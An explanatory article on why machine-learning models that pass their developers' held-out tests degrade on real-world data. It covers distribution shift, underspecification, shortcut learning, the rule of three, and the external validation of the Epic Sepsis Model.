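# Why AI models that pass their developer's tests fail on real-world data, and who must watch them after release

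## What a test score promises and what it leaves out

A machine-learning model is a program that gets its rules from examples instead of having them written by hand. Its developer, the organisation that trains and tests it, collects examples with known answers (scans with diagnoses, photographs with names). The developer then runs a procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs mostly match those answers, and tests the model against a specification, usually a minimum score on chosen tests. If the model meets the specification, the developer declares it finished and hands it over to a deployer, such as a hospital or a police force, which puts it to use. Sometimes the developer and deployer are the same company.

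Models that pass this procedure often do worse in use. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) calls this decline routine. Its examples include medical-imaging models that underdiagnose patients from under-represented groups, clinical risk scores that lose accuracy when used at a different hospital, and language software that performs poorly on dialects. The usual explanation is distribution shift. A distribution is how often each kind of case occurs in a body of data, and a shift is any difference between the distribution of the developer's training and test data and that of the data the model receives in use.

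### The held-out test

Before training starts, the developer sets aside a random part of the data for testing and keeps it out of training. A score on the training examples would prove very little. The textbook chapter *Generalization in Classification* points out that if every example is unique, a program can get a perfect score by storing each one with its answer and looking it up, without being able to handle any new case. The model has not seen the held-out cases, so it cannot have memorised them.

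Write f for the finished model, x for an input (a scan, say) and y for the right answer. On a held-out test of n cases:

test error = (number of cases where f(x) ≠ y) / n

The developer wants to know the population error, the probability that f(x) ≠ y on a fresh case from P(x, y), the distribution that produced the data. Nobody can observe this directly, but the test error is an unbiased estimate of it, which means that the average test error over all the test sets one might have drawn equals the population error. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) states this result for a test set of any size. To be 95% confident that the test error is within one percentage point of the population error, a developer needs up to about 10,000 test cases, and halving that margin takes four times as many.

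The estimate is only as reliable as the separation between training and test data. MLweb's *Estimating the risk with a test sample* calls their independence a "warranty" and treats it as broken if the test cases play any part in training, including the tuning of settings. Reusing the test set also makes the estimate less reliable. A developer who tries twenty models on one test set can hardly rule out that one scored well by luck, and if each model is designed after seeing the last one's score, the test data have influenced the design.

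Even if the developer does all of this properly, the score describes only performance on P, and the model will be used on cases from elsewhere. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues from the case of automated driving that the users, environments and conditions behind a measurement are part of the claim itself. On that view, "97% accurate" is incomplete without saying on whom and where the model was tested. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt observes in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that the ranking of image classifiers carries over surprisingly well from one dataset to another, while their accuracies do not, even between similar datasets. Scores can therefore help a buyer choose between two such models, but they are much less useful to a hospital that wants to know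 how many mistakes to expect.

### An average over the wrong mixture

Take a specification that allows 3% error, and a model that errs on 2% of ordinary cases and on 30% of the cases in one subgroup. The subgroup might be patients whose hospital uses an older type of scanner. The overall error depends on how many of them there are:

| Subgroup's share of cases | Overall error | Against a 3% limit |
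|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00% | passes |
| 1% | 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 30% = 2.28% | passes |
| 20% | 0.80 × 2% + 0.20 × 30% = 7.60% | fails |

If such patients make up 1% of the test data, the model passes with an error well below the limit. In a region where they make up 20% of real cases, the same model's error is more than double the limit.

*Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (Poudel, 2026) gives an exact identity for this situation, worked out for environments that switch between calm and crisis. The change in overall error equals the change in the subgroup's share multiplied by the difference between the two groups' error rates. In this example, 0.19 × 28 percentage points gives 5.32 points, the gap between 2.28% and 7.6%. If either factor is zero, the overall error doesn't change, so a model that does equally well on both groups has the same overall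 error under any mixture of them. The identity is better at explaining failures than at predicting them. On 25 years of stock-index data, Poudel's estimate of the extra error tracked the real gaps well when it used the share of crisis periods that actually followed, but showed no significant relation to them when it used the training data alone.

Whether the developer could have caught the 30% error rate depends on how many subgroup cases were in the test set. A test set of 10,000 cases would contain about 100 from the subgroup, with about 30 errors among them, enough to notice if the developer counted them separately. A set of 1,000 would contain about ten, with perhaps three errors, though there could easily be one or five. If the test data contain no patients from the subgroup, the 2% score does not measure the model's performance on them at all. The model could get all of them right or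 all of them wrong, so if they make up a fifth of real cases, the overall error rate could be anywhere from 1.6% to 21.6%.

Counting results separately for each group is an old recommendation. *meval* (2025), a statistical toolbox for doing this, repeats it because failures on particular recording devices or protocols often do not show in the overall score. Medical-imaging researchers call this hidden stratification, a term that *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) credits to Oakden-Rayner and colleagues. But the developer has to know which groups to count. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) compared groups recorded in hospital metadata with groups that the researchers discovered in the data. Accuracy ranged from 0.80 to 0.94 across the recorded groups and from 0.61 to 0.92 across the discovered ones. Part of that wider spread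 may come from how common the condition was in each discovered group (8% in one, 61% in another), but the paper concludes that this alone does not account for the disparities.

### Coverage, and an unusual kind of bug

Coverage means having enough examples of a given kind of case to teach the model about it and to check the result. *Representation Bias in Data* (Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues, 2022) says a dataset covers a case q if more than k of its examples represent q, where k is a chosen threshold. Rules of thumb put k at around 30, or between 20 and 50, but the right value depends on the application.

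A dataset needs to be representative and to have enough examples of each group, and it can meet either requirement without the other. If pregnant people are 5% of the patients, a random sample of 200 patients contains about ten of them. The sample is representative, but ten patients are too few to teach a model much about pregnancy.

Shahbazi and colleagues also describe an experiment in which models had to decide whether a point on a picture lay inside the outline of a cat. The experimenters scattered random training points over the picture, labelled each one inside or outside, and then deleted all the points in a patch around one ear. They trained several kinds of model. Each missed fewer than 5% of the cat's points overall, but the miss rate rose as high as 54% in the patch with no training data. The models had joined the edges of the body on either side of the gap, cutting off the ear.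 When the experimenters instead deleted a patch far from the outline, performance there differed from the overall figure by only about 4%. Missing data therefore do harm where the correct answer changes inside the gap, and a developer cannot tell from the overall score whether a gap is of this kind.

This is a strange kind of bug by the standards of ordinary software. When a payroll program computes the wrong tax, some line of code differs from what the programmer intended, and an engineer can find it, fix it and write a test so that it stays fixed. In the cat experiment the code ran as written. The training procedure found a rule that fitted the data, which is its whole job, and in the patch without data nothing constrained the rule. Rereading the code would turn up nothing, and no error message would appear. (Many different rules may fit the same data equally well and disagree elsewhere,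 a situation researchers call underspecification.)

The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a company that needed a roadside detector for self-driving cars. Labelled photographs are expensive, so the company added images from a game engine to its training data. The detector did very well on test images from the same engine but failed badly in a real car. The engine had drawn every roadside with the same simple texture, and the detector had learned to recognize that texture. The held-out test could not expose this because its images had the same texture.

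### Three kinds of shift

Let P be the distribution behind the training and test data, and Q the one in use. P(x) is how often each input occurs, P(y) is how often each outcome occurs, and P(y | x) is the chance of outcome y given input x. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) sets out the standard kinds of shift compactly:

- **Covariate shift.** The inputs change and their relation to the outcomes does not: Q(x) ≠ P(x), while Q(y | x) = P(y | x). A developer trains a model on photographs of cats and dogs, and users send it cartoons.
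- **Label shift**, or prior probability shift. The outcomes become more or less frequent, while each outcome looks the same as before: Q(y) ≠ P(y), while Q(x | y) = P(x | y). During an epidemic more patients have the disease, with the same symptoms.
- **Concept shift.** The relation itself changes: Q(y | x) ≠ P(y | x). Psychiatrists revise the criteria for a disorder, and the same patient now gets a different diagnosis.

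The scanner example is a covariate shift if an image from the old machine means the same thing in both places. Real cases are often less clear-cut. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes that researchers like to assume a pure covariate or pure label shift partly because this keeps the mathematics manageable, and that critics consider neither assumption sufficient on its own for common tasks.

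A shift can also start with the developer's own choice of data. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a startup developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the startup took samples from university students instead. A model could have separated the two groups almost perfectly, but it would have relied on differences in age, hormone levels, diet and exercise. The model itself can also cause a shift. If a lender's model favours applicants who wear Oxford shoes, applicants will soon start wearing them without becoming any more creditworthy. Shift that builds up over time after release is called drift, and engineers have developed methods for detecting it.

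No method can handle every possible shift. The same chapter gives an extreme example in which the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped while the pictures stay the same. Someone who sees only the pictures can't detect the change. Any claim that a model will work in a new setting therefore rests on an assumption about how that setting differs from the one where it was tested.

### Thin coverage and absent coverage

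When coverage is thin and the shift is in the inputs, a developer can correct for part of it by reweighting the test cases. Each case gets a weight of w(x) = Q(x) / P(x), how common it is in use divided by how common it is in the data. In the scanner example, each subgroup case gets a weight of 0.20 / 0.01 = 20 and each ordinary case gets 0.80 / 0.99, or about 0.81. On a test of 10,000 cases with 30 errors in the subgroup and 198 elsewhere, the weighted error is (30 × 20 + 198 × 0.81) / 10,000, or about 7.6%. This is the true error rate for the new region, and the developer can calculate it by knowing the mixture of patients there, without collecting their diagnoses.

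That estimate is less precise because most of it now depends on 100 patients. Its 95% margin grows from roughly 0.3 percentage points either way to about 1.8. Reweighting the training data has a similar weakness. Each subgroup example counts twenty times as much in training, but the examples still come from the same few people, with all their peculiarities. This is one reason practitioners often cap the weights.

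Reweighting fails when the developer's data contain no cases from a subgroup, because P(x) = 0 and the ratio divides by zero. Ulichney and Coston, who use a more complex estimator similar to reweighting, have to assume that the ratio stays below some finite limit. They also have to assume that inputs and outcomes are related in the same way in both places, which they note nobody can test directly from the available data. For a subgroup with no cases, the developer can collect new data or assume that its cases are similar enough to the others. That assumption may be right, as it was for the harmless patch in the cat picture, but the test score is not evidence for it.

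Even a very large dataset can also lack outcomes for some of the people in it. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it made the loan, and a hospital learns a test result only for the patients it tested. Ulichney and Coston treat this as a distinct problem, called selective labels. The bank's records include rejected applicants' income and age, but not whether they would have repaid. A held-out test on the labelled cases therefore measures how well the model does only on people whom an earlier decision-maker picked.

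### Sensitivity, specificity and the threshold

A single error rate counts a missed cancer and a false alarm equally, so medicine and policing use finer measures. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model flags. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly does not flag, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-cases that it wrongly flags. Most models produce a score rather than a yes or no, so somebody has to choose the threshold above which the system raises an alert or reports a match. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed cases.

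AUC summarizes a model's performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A nurse or police officer who receives an alert instead needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that are correct. This share depends heavily on how common positive cases are.

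*Simple tools for understanding risks* describes a question that researchers asked experienced doctors about a screening test for bowel cancer. The cancer had a prevalence of 0.3%, and the test had a sensitivity of 50% and a false-positive rate of 3%. Out of 10,000 people, 30 have the cancer and the test finds 15 of them. It also flags about 299 of the 9,970 who are healthy. So 15 of 314 positives are real, a positive predictive value of about 5%. In a clinic where 3% of patients have the disease, that value rises to about 34%, even though the test's sensitivity and specificity are the same. This difference in prevalence is a label shift, and it would not change the AUC. A developer can therefore truthfully report a high AUC for a model whose alerts are mostly wrong in a particular hospital.

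For very rare conditions, even a tiny false positive rate can make most positive results wrong. *The First Positive* (2022) considers a condition that affects 1 person in 250,000. If the test produces no false positives, every positive result is correct, but with one false positive per 13,000 healthy people, only 4.9% of positive results are. A developer would have to test a great many healthy people to tell these two rates apart.

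### What a clean record proves

A developer who has seen no failures in n independent trials can say with 95% confidence only that the model's failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the model fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting that to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule, for n above 30, to surgeons who were reporting complication rates of zero, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*.

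*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports no failures in 20 trials of an automated evaluator, a result that still allows a failure rate as high as 13.9%. By the same equation, a developer needs 29 clean trials to put the rate below 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. The numbers are far larger for road deaths. Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked in *Driving to Safety* how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their reliability. To show a rate no worse than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the cars would need to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a fatality, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article on the study.

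When the rule is applied to one kind of case, n is the number of trials of that kind. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists apply it to each age and sex subgroup separately. Suppose the scanner model had made no mistakes on its 10,000 test cases. The bound would be 0.03% for all patients together, but 3% for the 100 patients from the older machine, which is the most the specification allows. There would be no bound for a kind of patient who never appeared in the test.

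## Experiments in which equally good models fail differently

Running the same training program twice on the same data usually produces two different models, because training starts from random internal numbers and goes through the examples in a random order. One setting, the random seed, controls both. Developers seldom worry about the seed, because models trained with different seeds get almost the same score on the held-out test. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues asked whether such models also behave alike on data from elsewhere. Their paper, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), was the first full statement of underspecification. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with equally good held-out scores.

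### Fifty copies of one image classifier

The researchers trained several models with the same code and data, changing only the random seed, and checked that the models scored similarly on held-out data. They then gave every model a stress test, which measures performance under one particular condition that the model may meet in use. If the models also score similarly on the stress test, the training procedure determines how they behave under that condition. If their scores differ widely, that behaviour depends on the arbitrary choice of seed.

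In *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, D'Amour and Heller (2021) trained fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, and each got about 75.9% of the held-out photographs right, give or take 0.11 percentage points. D'Amour and Heller then tested the copies on ImageNet-C, which contains the same kind of photographs after pixelation, motion blur and other damage. Accuracy on some of these tests varied "by orders of magnitude more" than on the undamaged photographs. They found a similar pattern in a larger model that had already learned from 300 million images, even though they changed the seed only in the last stage of its training.

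Each medical experiment used ten models. In one, the models learned to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, the same task as the screening system that Google took to clinics in Thailand and India. On photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data, AUC varied more between models than their held-out test results suggested it would (z = 2.47, p = 0.007). If the new camera did not affect the spread, a result this extreme would occur about seven times in a thousand.

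The other set of models was trained to recognise skin conditions, and the stress test scored each skin type separately. D'Amour and Heller describe similar variation here, but the statistics in the original paper give weaker support than their description suggests. The spread between models looks like more than noise only for type IV, a medium-brown skin type (p = 0.03), and one such value among several tests is weak evidence.

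The same method worked outside imaging. Language models trained from different seeds varied in how much they relied on associations between gender and occupation. Models that predict acute kidney injury from hospital records varied in how much they relied on the patient's physiology and on traces of hospital routine. If a hospital changed its routine, performance would drop most in the models that relied on it, and no one could have identified those models from their held-out scores.

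### How training settles on a rule

Suppose a model has to detect a disease in scans. In the developer's data, the presence of a lesion gives the right answer in 99% of cases. So does a small mark in the corner, because the hospital that treats most of the sick patients prints one on its scans. A larger test set from the same source would not distinguish a model that relies on the lesion from one that relies on the mark, because both have a 1% error rate on that source as a whole.

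Training adjusts the model's internal numbers in many small steps, each of which lowers the error on a few examples. If the random starting numbers happen to make the model respond slightly to the mark, the first steps strengthen that response. Once the model gets nearly all the answers right by using the mark, there is little error left for it to reduce by learning to use the lesion. A model trained from another random seed may rely on the lesion instead, or on a mixture of the two. At a hospital where half the patients are ill and the mark is unrelated to illness, the lesion rule still errs on 1% of scans, while the mark rule errs on 50%.

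*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) comes close to isolating this choice in an experiment where small language models learned to turn English statements into questions. The correct rule depends on grammatical structure and turns "The dog that has barked is hungry" into "Is the dog that has barked hungry?" A cruder rule based on word order might move the first auxiliary verb, giving "Has the dog that barked is hungry?" The two rules agree on simple statements, so the researchers trained models with 80 random seeds and tested them on sentences where the rules differ. With several mixtures of training data, the models' scores clustered at 0% and 100%, and few models scored near the average. On one mixture, models with three layers scored around 70%, while most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%.

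The mark on the scan is a shortcut, an accidental cue that goes with the right answer in the data but isn't reliably connected to it. People can't always see shortcuts. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 image-compression settings. They saved a chosen share of the images with their class's setting and the rest with random settings. As that share grew, the trained models did better on test images compressed according to the same scheme. On the original test images, accuracy barely changed at first, then fell as the link between setting and class became strong. The roadside detector did well on its game-engine test images because they shared the shortcuts in its training data.

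The link between compression and content in ordinary ImageNet is weak (0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1), so this experiment is better evidence of the mechanism than of the damage in practice. A more practical example comes from pathology, where laboratories stain tissue differently. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested whether ten large models for reading tissue slides detect these differences. According to a summary in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), the medical centre a slide came from could be predicted with 93–99% accuracy from the internal representations of all but one of the models. The classification errors were also related to the medical centre, which suggests that the models used this information and didn't merely contain it.

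If the mark in the scan example were right 99.9% of the time, it would predict better than the lesion on the held-out test, and models from nearly every seed would use it. D'Amour and colleagues treat this as a structural failure, separate from underspecification. When all the retrained copies fail in the same way, the developer needs different data or a different training goal. When only some fail, the existing procedure can already produce a good model, and the developer needs a test to identify it.

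### Large pretrained models

Most developers now adapt a model that someone else has trained on a huge body of data. The seed can still affect how the adapted model performs on new kinds of data, even when every run starts from the same model. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech-recognition model of about two billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) to 460 hours of audiobook recordings. They did this six times from identical starting parameters, using a different seed each time. The share of words the model got wrong differed between seeds by only 0.04 percentage points on held-out audiobooks, but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a more varied collection of recordings. The seed that did best on audiobooks did worst on Common Voice. For a version four times as large, adapted with three seeds, the differences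 were 0.06 points on audiobooks and 2.66 points on Common Voice.

The random seed also affected how well the model served different groups. For Black speakers, the worst-served group, the error rate varied by 4.68 points across the six seeds, while the usual error bar, calculated from a single trained model, was only 1.76 points wide. When a published fairness comparison uses one run per system, the differences it reports may therefore be due to chance rather than to the systems.

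Studies of pretraining are more reassuring. *PolyPythias* (2025) covers fifty training runs of language models, with ten seeds for each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. The runs were mostly very consistent, with a few outliers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that models assign to each next word. After diverging earlier in training, larger models became more alike again late in training, but smaller ones never did. Agreement was less reliable on rare words. The two results are compatible, since models can perform about equally well on a set of tasks and still assign different probabilities to particular words. Scale seems to reduce the differences between runs, but it helps least where examples are scarce.

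Larger models can still rely on some shortcuts. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public models that match images with text. In the hardest test, the models had to tell city cars from country cars in composite pictures, where both the background and a second object, such as a cow or a traffic light, could mislead. Each model's score was its accuracy on the worst of the eight combinations of car, background and object. Two models with almost the same ImageNet accuracy, 83.1% and 83.0%, scored 86.4% and 31.2% on this test. Because the models differ in design and training data, and not only by chance, this is not underspecification in the strict sense, where the same training procedure can produce different outcomes. But a buyer who relied on ImageNet accuracy would still have no warning of the gap.

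### Phones in two mines

The experiments so far varied only the model. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (Platte, Thomanek and colleagues, September 2026) also varied the test. Satellite navigation does not work underground, but ore and rock distort the earth's magnetic field slightly differently from place to place, which an ordinary smartphone can record. The researchers walked through a historic silver mine and a former uranium mine in Germany with several phones. They trained models to work out from a short stretch of recording which section of tunnel the phone was in and, in nearly all cases, which way it was moving.

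The score is macro-averaged precision. Precision for a location is the share of the model's reports of that location that were correct, or zero if the model never reported it. The score is the average across locations, with each counting equally. It does not measure distance, so being one section off counts as badly as being at the wrong end of the mine. The silver mine had 95 location classes, so guessing would score about 0.01.

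| Test data | Silver mine, median of 112 model set-ups | Uranium mine, best model |
|---|---|---|
| Random part of the same recordings | 0.992 | 0.999 |
| A phone absent from training | 0.797 | 0.826 |
| A phone and a person absent from training | 0.532 | 0.611 |

In the silver mine, each set-up's score on a random split was higher than its own score on a new phone by a median of 0.14, and higher than its score on a new person by 0.41. The main reason is leakage. The models read overlapping windows of up to 700 measurements, and a random split puts one window in the training data and its neighbour in the test data. When the longest windows start one measurement apart, neighbours share 99.86% of their content. The study shows that a change of person can matter a great deal, but two people per mine are too few to show how much it usually matters. In the uranium mine, each person always carried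 the same phones, so the effect of a new person is hard to separate from the effect of a new phone.

The random split was no better for choosing between models. A rank correlation of 1 means that two tests put the models in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The random split had a rank correlation of 0.33 with the new-phone test and 0.30 with the new-person test. Even this weak agreement came from 16 set-ups that used only the overall strength of the magnetic field and failed on all three tests. Without them, the correlations were −0.05 and −0.11, while the correlation between the two harder tests was 0.82. A separate comparison of eight input formats was too small to rule out moderate agreement.

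One of those formats added the phone's tilt to the magnetic readings. In the uranium mine, this raised the score by 0.010 on the random split but lowered it by 0.202 with a new phone and by 0.174 with a new person. The random split therefore favoured the model that did worse in the other two tests. Tilt looks like a shortcut here, since it partly reflects how a particular person carried a particular phone.

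Thirty-four months after the first recordings, the researchers returned to the silver mine with the unchanged models and a phone that had not existed during training. For the best input format, tested with a person who was also new to the models, the median score fell from 0.656 in the first campaign to 0.187 over all the original locations. Half of that fall occurred because only 42 of the 95 location classes were still accessible. On those 42, the score was 0.422, compared with 0.024 for guessing. Changes in the magnetic signatures account for at most the remaining loss of about 23 points. Some of that loss may come from position errors, because the old markers were gone and the team could only reconstruct their positions approximately.

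In one set-up, 34 of 77 identical training runs produced models that always reported the same location. This is not underspecification, because any test would expose such a model, but it shows why the average of several runs is a poor guide to the single model that a deployer receives.

### What more data can fix

More data help if they contain cases in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. More data of the same kind may not help, and may even make the problem worse. When Ginjala and colleagues went from 100 to 460 hours of clean audiobook recordings, the spread between seeds grew by a factor of 1.37. Adding harder recordings, for a total of 960 hours, reduced the seed's effect. With 460 hours, the seed mattered more than the degree of audio compression, a deliberate design choice, on 23 of 30 fairness measures. With 960 hours, it did so on only 6. Their experiments could not establish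 how much of the improvement came from variety and how much from volume.

The audit by Sarridis and colleagues also suggests that training data matters more than model size. Performance on the worst group of car pictures had almost no correlation with the number of parameters (0.05) but a moderate correlation with the size of the training set (0.41). Models trained on a carefully filtered collection of about two billion images averaged 78.7% on that group, against 54.1% for an unfiltered collection of similar size. The two averages cover different model designs, but models of the same design also tended to do better when trained on larger collections and on filtered ones.

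*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* also summarises a second audit, which covered 20 pathology models. Models with more training data tended to be more robust (a correlation of 0.69), but none was fully robust. Standardising the stain colours and correcting the models' internal representations did not eliminate the drop in performance between medical centres.

### What stress tests can fix

D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of stress test. A developer can score subgroups separately, as with the skin types, or test on shifted data, as with the new camera. The third is to change one detail of an input and check that the output responds as it should. For instance, changing "he" to "she" in a sentence about a surgeon should not alter a prediction about the surgeon's job.

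If retrained copies of a model differ, a developer can use a stress test to choose a good one. But the test covers only conditions that somebody thought of, and passing one test is limited evidence that a model will pass another. In the audit of 194 models, ImageNet accuracy correlated with worst-group accuracy at 0.68 when there was one misleading cue, but only at 0.27 when there were two. A developer who keeps adjusting a model until it passes a stress test also makes that test less informative, as with an ordinary held-out set.

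Training on the difficult cases can also reduce accuracy on ordinary ones. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two vision-language models on pictures containing many kinds of misleading cue. As the variety of cues grew, the models handled unseen kinds better, but their accuracy on ordinary pictures fell.

Training a model repeatedly can show how much its performance depends on luck. Platte and colleagues recommend at least 59 runs for a dependable lower limit on performance. The number comes from the equation behind the rule of three, with p set to 5%. With 95% confidence, at least 95% of future runs would do better than the worst of the 59. The 59 runs would take 22 hours on a graphics processor for the mine models, but they are not feasible for a model that takes months to train. Eight of the mine study's 282 repeats of one set-up were also weak, and at about 3% of the total they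 were too few for a 5% limit to reveal.

### Which split to use

The easiest remedy is often to divide the existing data differently. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical researchers, recommends matching the split to the intended use. A model that will diagnose new patients needs to be tested on patients whose data wasn't used in training. If a model will make personal predictions for people whose data it was trained on, splitting each person's records between training and test sets may be right. Both sets can also include data from the same hospitals if the model will be used in the same mix of hospitals.

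How the data is split into training and test sets can change which model scores better. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026) compared two families of models that predict a ship's fuel use. One family scored better on a random split, and the other scored better when the models were trained on earlier voyages and tested on later ones. The researchers repeated the random split ten times and got almost identical scores, so repetition did not reveal the problem. In *Beyond IID* (2026), a random split of one grouped dataset made the task so easy that almost every model had zero error.

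*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), which covers 2,047 datasets, finds random splits adequate for typical benchmark data without a time structure. The difference between scores on a random split and a realistic one can also vary, so no fixed correction applies. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) compared a random split with tests on four later days for models that predict clicks on advertisements. The random split's AUC ranged from 0.0157 higher to 0.0042 lower, depending on the day.

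A better split also does little to improve the model. When Platte and colleagues compared matched set-ups after 34 months, those trained for the random, new-phone and new-person tests scored 0.333, 0.342 and 0.343, differences too small to count as an advantage. Developers can hold out only data they already have. One set-up, trained 299 times, had a median score of 0.953 when the test phone was one of the three from the first campaign. Nearly three years later, the same 299 models had a median of 0.407 when tested with the newer phone at the locations that were still accessible.

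## The Epic Sepsis Model in American hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. About one in three patients who die in an American hospital has it. Early treatment saves lives, but the early symptoms are vague. More than half of US hospitals and health systems use record-keeping software from Epic Systems, which in 2018 released the Epic Sepsis Model to warn staff before sepsis sets in. Every 15 to 20 minutes, the model uses the patient's electronic record to calculate a score from 0 to 100. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert, and Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8.

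Version 1 was a penalised logistic regression, a weighted sum of recorded facts such as laboratory results and medications, trained with a penalty that keeps the weights small. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic developed it with data from more than 400,000 patient encounters (visits or stays) at three health systems from 2013 to 2015. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, all with the same fixed weights. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

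### The Michigan test

In June 2021, researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, published an external validation of the Epic Sepsis Model. An external validation tests a finished model on data from a place or period that its developer did not use. This one covered 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports an AUC of 0.63.

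The researchers also counted alerts at a threshold of 6. According to a summary by the NHLBI, a US government research institute, sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalisations, about 7% of the total. The model missed 1,709 of these, yet it raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations, or 18% of the total.

The model therefore caught 843 of 2,552 cases, a sensitivity of 33%. It also raised an alert in 6,128 of the 35,903 hospitalisations without sepsis, which gives a specificity of 83%. With the sepsis rate at 6.6% before rounding, the positive predictive value is:

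(sensitivity × rate) / (sensitivity × rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − rate))

= (0.33 × 0.066) / (0.33 × 0.066 + 0.17 × 0.934) ≈ 12%

Staff would have to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Even if the model had caught every case at the same specificity, only 29% of its alerts would have been correct, because patients without sepsis outnumber those with it fourteen to one.

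An alert is most useful when clinicians have not yet acted. In 183 hospitalisations, 7% of the sepsis cases, the model flagged a patient who had not received antibiotics in time. The researchers presented this as a poor result. Epic defended the model by citing the same 183 cases as patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. Both readings are fair, but the hospital would have had to deal with alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations to reach those patients, or about 38 for each of the 183.

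### Epic's reply

Epic objected that the Michigan researchers had tested a "hypothetical configuration" (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). It said the researchers' low threshold would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while ward doctors and nurses would use a higher one. Epic also told Tech Brew (2021) that the set-up lacked the validation and tuning hospitals need to do before deployment.

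A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but the model would have missed more than the 67% of cases it already missed. The threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range, and a Michigan Medicine committee had chosen it for the hospital's own alerts. The AUC is calculated across all thresholds, so changing the threshold could not have raised it from 0.63 to 0.76.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap to how sepsis was defined and accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong under its own definition. Epic took its sepsis cases from billing records, although hospitals and departments bill differently. It also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). "It's essentially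 trying to predict what physicians are already doing," Singh said of the model, in a remark that Tech Brew reprinted.

Epic took its sepsis labels from billing records, which left out patients whose sepsis no clinician had recognised. An early warning could help these patients most. Testing the model on held-out data could not reveal the omission, because the labels for that data came from the same records.

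### Predictions made before treatment

Version 1 also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so the order helps to predict sepsis but gives the doctor no new information. This is a form of label leakage, in which the inputs contain part of the answer.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the model depended on such clues. The study used 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, 3,766 of them with sepsis. It tested the model on each patient's highest score before a cut-off, then repeated the test with earlier cut-offs. The earliest was the first sign that a clinician was planning treatment, meaning an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test common in suspected sepsis). In 85% of sepsis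 cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before treatment began, the model was no better than guessing. All three rows come from the same model at the same hospital, so a change of population cannot explain the differences. Moving the cut-off for predictions from discharge to the time patients met the sepsis criteria lowered the AUC by 25 points, more than the 13 to 20 point gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's in 2021. Timing alone could therefore explain that earlier gap, but confirming this would require a calculation with Epic's own labels.

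The further fall from 0.62 to 0.47 has at least two causes. The record contains less information earlier in a stay, which makes prediction harder for any model, and Epic's model relied on what clinicians had already done. To estimate the first effect, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, leaving out clinicians' orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, a loss of 9 points compared with 15 for Epic's model. This suggests, roughly, that more than half of the loss came from having to predict earlier and the rest from Epic's reliance on clinicians' actions.

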